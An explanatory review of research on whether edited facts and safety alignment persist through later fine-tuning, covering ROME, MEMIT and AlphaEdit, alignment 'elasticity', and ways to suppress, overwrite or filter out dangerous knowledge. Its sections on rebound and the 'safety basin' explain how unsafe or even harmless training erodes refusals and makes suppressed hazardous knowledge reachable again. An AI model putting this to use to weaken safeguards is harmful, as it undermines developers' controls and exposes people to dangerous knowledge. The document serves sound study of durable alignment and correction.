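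The content of the later training matters too. Training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, usually removed more edits than training on the reasoning questions did. The largest gap was in GPT-J, whose edit success rate was 76% after HotpotQA and 90% after the reasoning questions.

The study also reports the share of successful edits that later failed, but these figures are unreliable. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, it reports a share of 25%, although the success rate fell from 90% to 50%. If both figures use the same criterion, at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed.

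Facts learned in pretraining survive later training much better than edited facts do. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model already knew. They removed text about the tested facts from the later training data, so the model never saw a direct contradiction. After instruction training, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer for 37% of facts edited with ROME and 63% of facts edited by fine-tuning one layer. It still answered about 82% of the original facts correctly.

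A third method, MALMEN, trains a separate network to compute the edits. Accuracy on its edits also ended at about 82%, after falling from 100% during the later training. Accuracy on the original facts had already dropped from 100% to about 80% when Wen and Zhang edited the model, but the later training hardly changed it, so the original facts were more robust than the edits. MALMEN changed the last six layers, while ROME changed layer 6, so MALMEN's advantage over ROME may come from the location of the edit.

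The model's confidence in an answer was a poor predictor of whether the answer would survive later training. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the probability of the new answers above 99%. The original facts had far lower probabilities but survived training better. Changing one matrix can make the model very confident in an answer, but the answer then depends on that matrix and on the key that triggers it.

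### Which layers to leave alone

Wen and Zhang could protect edits by freezing part of the model. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only the layers after a chosen point. When that point was layer 40, the edits survived as well as the original facts. In another test, they edited layer 10 and trained five neighbouring layers at a time. Edits disappeared most often when those five were centred on layer 10. However, a model with frozen layers needs more training to learn the new task and may learn it less well.

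Cheng and colleagues report the opposite, that training only the unedited layers removes more edits than training every layer. With 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama-2-7B, the edit success rate was 72% after training only the unedited layers, 66% after training only the edited layers and 98% after training all of them. With 1,000 edits, the rates were 60%, 58% and 90.55%, respectively.

This result may come from a mix-up in the data. The figures for all layers, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to the study's main results for GPT-2 XL. The main results for Llama-2-7B are 61–66% and 52–57% after training adapters. With the Llama-2-7B figures, training every layer removes at least as many edits as training only some, and the conflict with Wen and Zhang largely disappears.

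Training the unedited layers still damages the edit somewhat, possibly because it changes the keys. In the earlier AlphaEdit example, the edit relied only on the third number of the key (0.6, 0, 0.8). If later training changes the earlier layers in a way that lowers that number from 0.8 to 0.4, the edit works at half strength even though its own weights haven't changed. AlphaEdit may be especially vulnerable to this because it relies on directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

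Cheng and colleagues offer a different explanation, that later training can freely overwrite those unused directions. But one step of plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix by

ΔW = −η g kᵀ

where k is the key from the training text and g is the gradient at the matrix's output. If k has almost no component in a direction, the step hardly changes the weights there. Common optimisers enlarge small gradients, so some overwriting is possible. Measuring the keys of edited facts before and after training would show which explanation is right.

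### When neither answer survives

When an edit fades, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to say that the French engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After further training, the model said London. In another example, they edited the model to place an Indian television series in Poland, and after further training it answered India again. In a third, the model repeated a word from the question. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

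Wen and Zhang tracked 50 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL during further training on web text. On average, the new answer quickly became less likely, the original answer stayed unlikely, and other answers in the same category became more likely. The table shows results for the prompt "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" after an edit that changed the answer from Microsoft to Apple.

| Stage | Most probable next tokens |
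|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20%, "the" 11% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
| After 0.8 passes through the training text | Intel 18%, Apple 13%, IBM 6% |
| After 2 passes | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model answers "Intel" because it falls back on a common word of the right type. This explanation is simpler than a spurious attractor, though "Intel" could be one. In their examples, the edits that lasted had common answers such as "English" and "piano", while one that disappeared had the rare answer "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. The wide spread of probabilities after training also looks more like a guess about technology companies than a settled memory.

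Partial decay can produce a third answer as well. Suppose an edit lowers the score of "Paris" more than it raises the score of "Philadelphia", and let s be the share of the edit that remains:

Paris = 4 − 10s, London = 2, Philadelphia = 5s

With the whole edit in place (s = 1), Philadelphia wins by 5 to 2. At s = 0.3, the scores are 1 for Paris, 2 for London and 1.5 for Philadelphia, so London wins. At s = 0, Paris wins again. The Windows edit also lowered the old answer below the runner-up. Microsoft had 1.3 times Nokia's probability before the edit and less than a quarter of Nokia's probability afterwards. However, decay alone would favour Nokia, the original runner-up, so the later training must have changed something else that favoured Intel.

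Two controls could distinguish between these explanations. The first asks the trained model who developed an invented phone system. If it outputs "Intel", that is probably its default answer to such questions. The second changes the edit's target from Apple to Toyota. If the third answer becomes "Honda", it comes from remnants of the edit. "Intel" would count as a spurious attractor only if it also returned after small changes to the weights.

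In most of these runs, unrelated training weakened the edit without restoring the original answer, so the old belief did not act as an attractor. Cheng and colleagues' activation measurements are consistent with this. Fine-tuning changed activations more than editing did, and in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit, whereas a pull back to the old belief should point in the opposite direction to the edit.

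### Undoing an edit on purpose

To restore the old answer after an edit, one can apply a second edit with the two answers swapped. *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT and single-layer fine-tuning. The tests used about 1,000 facts and started from a fresh model for each edit or batch of edits. After the reverse edit, the model gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one in 98.9–100% of cases.

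But the reverse edit didn't restore the original model. Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J typically left its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, 2% above the original value. The reverse edit raised it to 8% above the original value.

A score that appears to show a full recovery is also misleading. One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the test for side effects asks about other native speakers of French. Fine-tuning one layer lowered the score on such tests to 10%, and the reverse edit raised it to 99%. If the reverse edit makes the model say "French" too readily, its answers to these questions will still be marked correct. Questions about native speakers of English would reveal the error.

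About four in 1,000 ROME edits made the model's predictions collapse, and the reverse edit didn't repair them. The same four facts caused collapses in both models. All four concern locations or twin cities, and Caddeo and colleagues suggest that the many connections between places explain the collapses. But the cause could equally be that all four prompts begin with a one-word subject, such as "Chicago", so ROME was editing the first token, which has no earlier words for context.

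If the old belief were still an attractor after the edit, restoring it should be easier than replacing it was. With MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, the reverse edit generalised better to new wordings than the original edit (96% against 81%), but with ROME it generalised slightly worse (96% against 98%). A proper test would scale each edit up from zero and find the smallest strength that changes the answer in each direction.

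A small project by Le-Cascarino, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, studies the same question for synthetic document fine-tuning. It trains a false belief into a model, then tries to train it out with several ways of framing the reversal. The design suits the question, but the main outcomes rest on 34 test questions. At that size, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the evidence is only suggestive.

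Restoring a saved copy of the weights undoes an edit exactly. Keeping the edit in a separate adapter also works, as long as nobody has trained the rest of the model around it. Caddeo and colleagues describe an attempt by Youssef and others to recover the original answers from the edited weights alone. This would help when an attacker made the edit and no clean copy exists.

### Elasticity: the pull of pretraining

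Single facts fade towards default answers, and a related theory concerns whole patterns of behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models are elastic. On this view, alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) moves the model away from its pretrained behaviour, and further training lets it return.

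They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so better prediction means a shorter code. They assume that a trained model encodes all its training data as one pool, with each dataset weighted by its size.

For example, suppose pretraining contains 1,000 replies to some kind of request, and 10% of them are refusals. Alignment training adds 10 replies, of which 90% are refusals, so the refusal rate in the pooled data is 10.8%. Adding one reply that complies lowers this rate very slightly. It makes the code for an average alignment reply 0.0013 bits longer and the code for an average pretraining reply 0.000013 bits shorter. The change is 100 times as large for the alignment data because that dataset has one-hundredth as many replies.

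The ratio follows from the fact that the pooled rate is already the best single code for the two datasets together. A tiny change to an optimum leaves the total length the same, to a first approximation:

|D₁|Δ₁ + |D₂|Δ₂ = 0

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ the change in code length per reply. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more.

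However, the equation also shows that the theorem is too strong. According to the theorem, a small disturbance changes both code lengths in the same direction, but if the total stays the same, one must rise while the other falls. Which one rises depends on the new data. If the added reply had been a refusal, the alignment data would have become easier to encode. The theory therefore explains why a small dataset's influence is fragile, but it doesn't show that every disturbance weakens alignment.

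To prove the theorem, Ji and colleagues assume that response probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are much more probable than the rest. They call this the main limitation of the theory, but the ratio above holds without it. The assumption of a single pool is a bigger problem because it ignores the order of training, so the theory can't describe a return to an earlier state. In the example, the pooled model refuses only 11% of requests, whereas a real aligned model refuses far more because its alignment training came last.

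### Do models actually spring back?

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving towards pretrained behaviour is easier than moving away from it. They trained Llama models in three stages, saved a copy after each stage and collected answers from every copy. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and about 0.1. But loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are. If a model's answers become more varied as training goes on, the later answers are harder for any copy to learn. Subtracting each copy's loss on its own answers would correct for this.

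The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

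Ordinary training can produce the fast start without any elasticity. If a model gives the target answer probability q, the gradient on that answer's score is proportional to 1 − q. A model that gives unsafe answers a probability of 1% gets about twice the gradient of one that gives them 50%. But this doesn't explain why the safer models ended up less safe, and that result is the best evidence for rebound.

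Even so, rebound under unsafe training differs from the return that an attractor predicts. A released spring moves back by itself, but a model's weights stay fixed when training stops. Unsafe examples also push the model in the direction it is supposed to move by itself. The closest equivalent to releasing the spring is training the model on harmless, unrelated data.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on 3,000 harmless instructions, chosen from 15,000 either at random or by the size of the gradient each one produced. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to adversarial prompts.

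| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also brought the models' predictions closest to those of the pretrained version, as elasticity predicts, but the format of the examples may be responsible. Bach and colleagues found that large gradients mostly came from tasks with short answers, where the aligned model would have written a long one. Training on these teaches the model to be brief, and a pretrained model may be brief too. The large gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights than medium ones did (a cosine of 0.119 against 0.104 in one part of Qwen's last layer), and the middle layers showed no such effect. Training on long, chatty examples with equally large gradients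 would help test whether format is the cause.

Bach and colleagues also describe alignment as a "safety basin" with sharp edges, meaning a region of weights in which the model refuses harmful requests. This region would be a basin of attraction only if training on neutral data brought a disturbed model back to the centre, but in their results, training on harmless data moved models towards the edge.

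Later training therefore tends to weaken what a model learned from little data. A model's broad habits can move partway back to what they were after pretraining, and its answers about edited facts often shift to a common answer, but neither result requires an attractor to explain it.

### Suppressing, overwriting or never learning

This weakness also matters for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. A developer can suppress such knowledge after pretraining, overwrite it with false information, or keep it out of the training data.

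Suppression usually means training the model to refuse, or disrupting its activations when the subject comes up. The model can still hold the knowledge, so further training only has to weaken the suppression to make that knowledge accessible again. Bach and colleagues' results show that training on harmless data can do this unintentionally.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang and colleagues (2025) explored overwriting what models know about a dangerous subject by training them on documents that give a false account of it. If such a model stops refusing, it gives a wrong answer. This adds a safeguard beyond refusal, but the true account may still be in the weights. Because synthetic documents can change a belief in either direction, training on documents with the true account might restore it. Le-Cascarino's project is too small to show how easily.

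O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than existing post-training methods. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and filtering can't fix a model that has already been pretrained.

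A measure from the psychology of memory would put all three approaches on one scale. Let T₀ be the amount of training that a model with no knowledge of the subject needs to reach a certain test score, and T the amount that the treated model needs. The savings are

1 − T/T₀

If a model whose knowledge was suppressed needs 1 million tokens to relearn a subject, and a model that never learned it needs 100 million, the savings are 99%, so nearly all the knowledge was still there. Savings near zero would mean retraining has to teach the subject from scratch. A fair comparison of the approaches should use the same model, subject and retraining data.

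### A test plan for a correction

Suppose a model gives an outdated maximum dose for a medicine and a developer corrects it. The developer should run the same tests on the corrected dose and on about 50 reference facts about other medicines that the model already got right. The thresholds below are illustrative and should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

| Test | What to do | Pass | Fail |
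|---|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrases** | Ask for the dose in 200 ways, including other languages and system prompts. | At least 95% correct | Below 85% |
| **Indirect use** | Set tasks that depend on the dose without mentioning it, such as checking a prescription. | At least 85% consistent with the correction | Below 65% |
| **Challenge** | Object twice without giving evidence, and ask the model to criticise a text that states the correct dose. | Keeps the correction in at least 90% of conversations | Below 75% |
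| **New evidence** | Show a credible notice that the dose has changed again. | Accepts it in at least 90% of cases | Below 70% |
| **Unrelated facts** | Retest facts about the same medicine, facts with the same answer and a random sample. | At most 1 point worse than before | More than 3 points worse |
| **Further fine-tuning** | Train the model on the data it will receive next, then repeat all the tests. | Loses at most 5 points more than the reference facts | Loses more than 15 points more |

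Results between the two thresholds need more testing. A score of 90% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With fewer questions the margin would be wider, and a fail could easily look like a pass.

The different system prompts matter because trained beliefs can weaken outside the setting used in training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models to react like a person who holds a certain belief, such as that they are incapable. When given another role, the models showed 44–88% of the original effect.

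The new-evidence test should also compare the correction's evidence weight with that of the reference facts. A weight four times theirs would suggest that the model now resists new evidence too strongly, while a weight a quarter of theirs would suggest that the correction is fragile. The developer should put new facts about other medicines in the prompt to check that the model still uses them.

Testing accuracy on unrelated facts may miss some of the damage a correction does. The LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training made true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. A developer who uses synthetic documents should therefore run a probe on ordinary statements before and after the correction, even if it is true.

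In the fine-tuning test, the developer should also give the uncorrected model the same training, to see what it would have answered anyway, and should count old, new and other answers separately. If the correction was to a wrong dose, another plausible wrong dose could be as dangerous as the original. In Wen and Zhang's experiment with Llama-3-8B, ROME edits lost about 63 points and MALMEN edits about 18, while the original facts lost almost nothing, so both methods would fail the test.

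### The cost of making a belief last

The methods that make a correction last can also make a mistake hard to remove, at least if the mistake is plausible. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the false Kansas result kept to it even after being warned that its recent training had included something false. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 lasting corrections, 2% of them are wrong from the start, and 5% of the rest go out of date within a year. After that year, the model would hold 69 false beliefs that users would find hard to argue it out of.

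The new-evidence test limits this risk because a correction fails if it leaves the model resisting good evidence as firmly as empty objections. The developer should also keep the original weights and a record of every correction, and practise removing one before release. For facts that change often, such as who holds an office, an external memory is usually better because someone can replace a fact in seconds, though the model may hold it less firmly.
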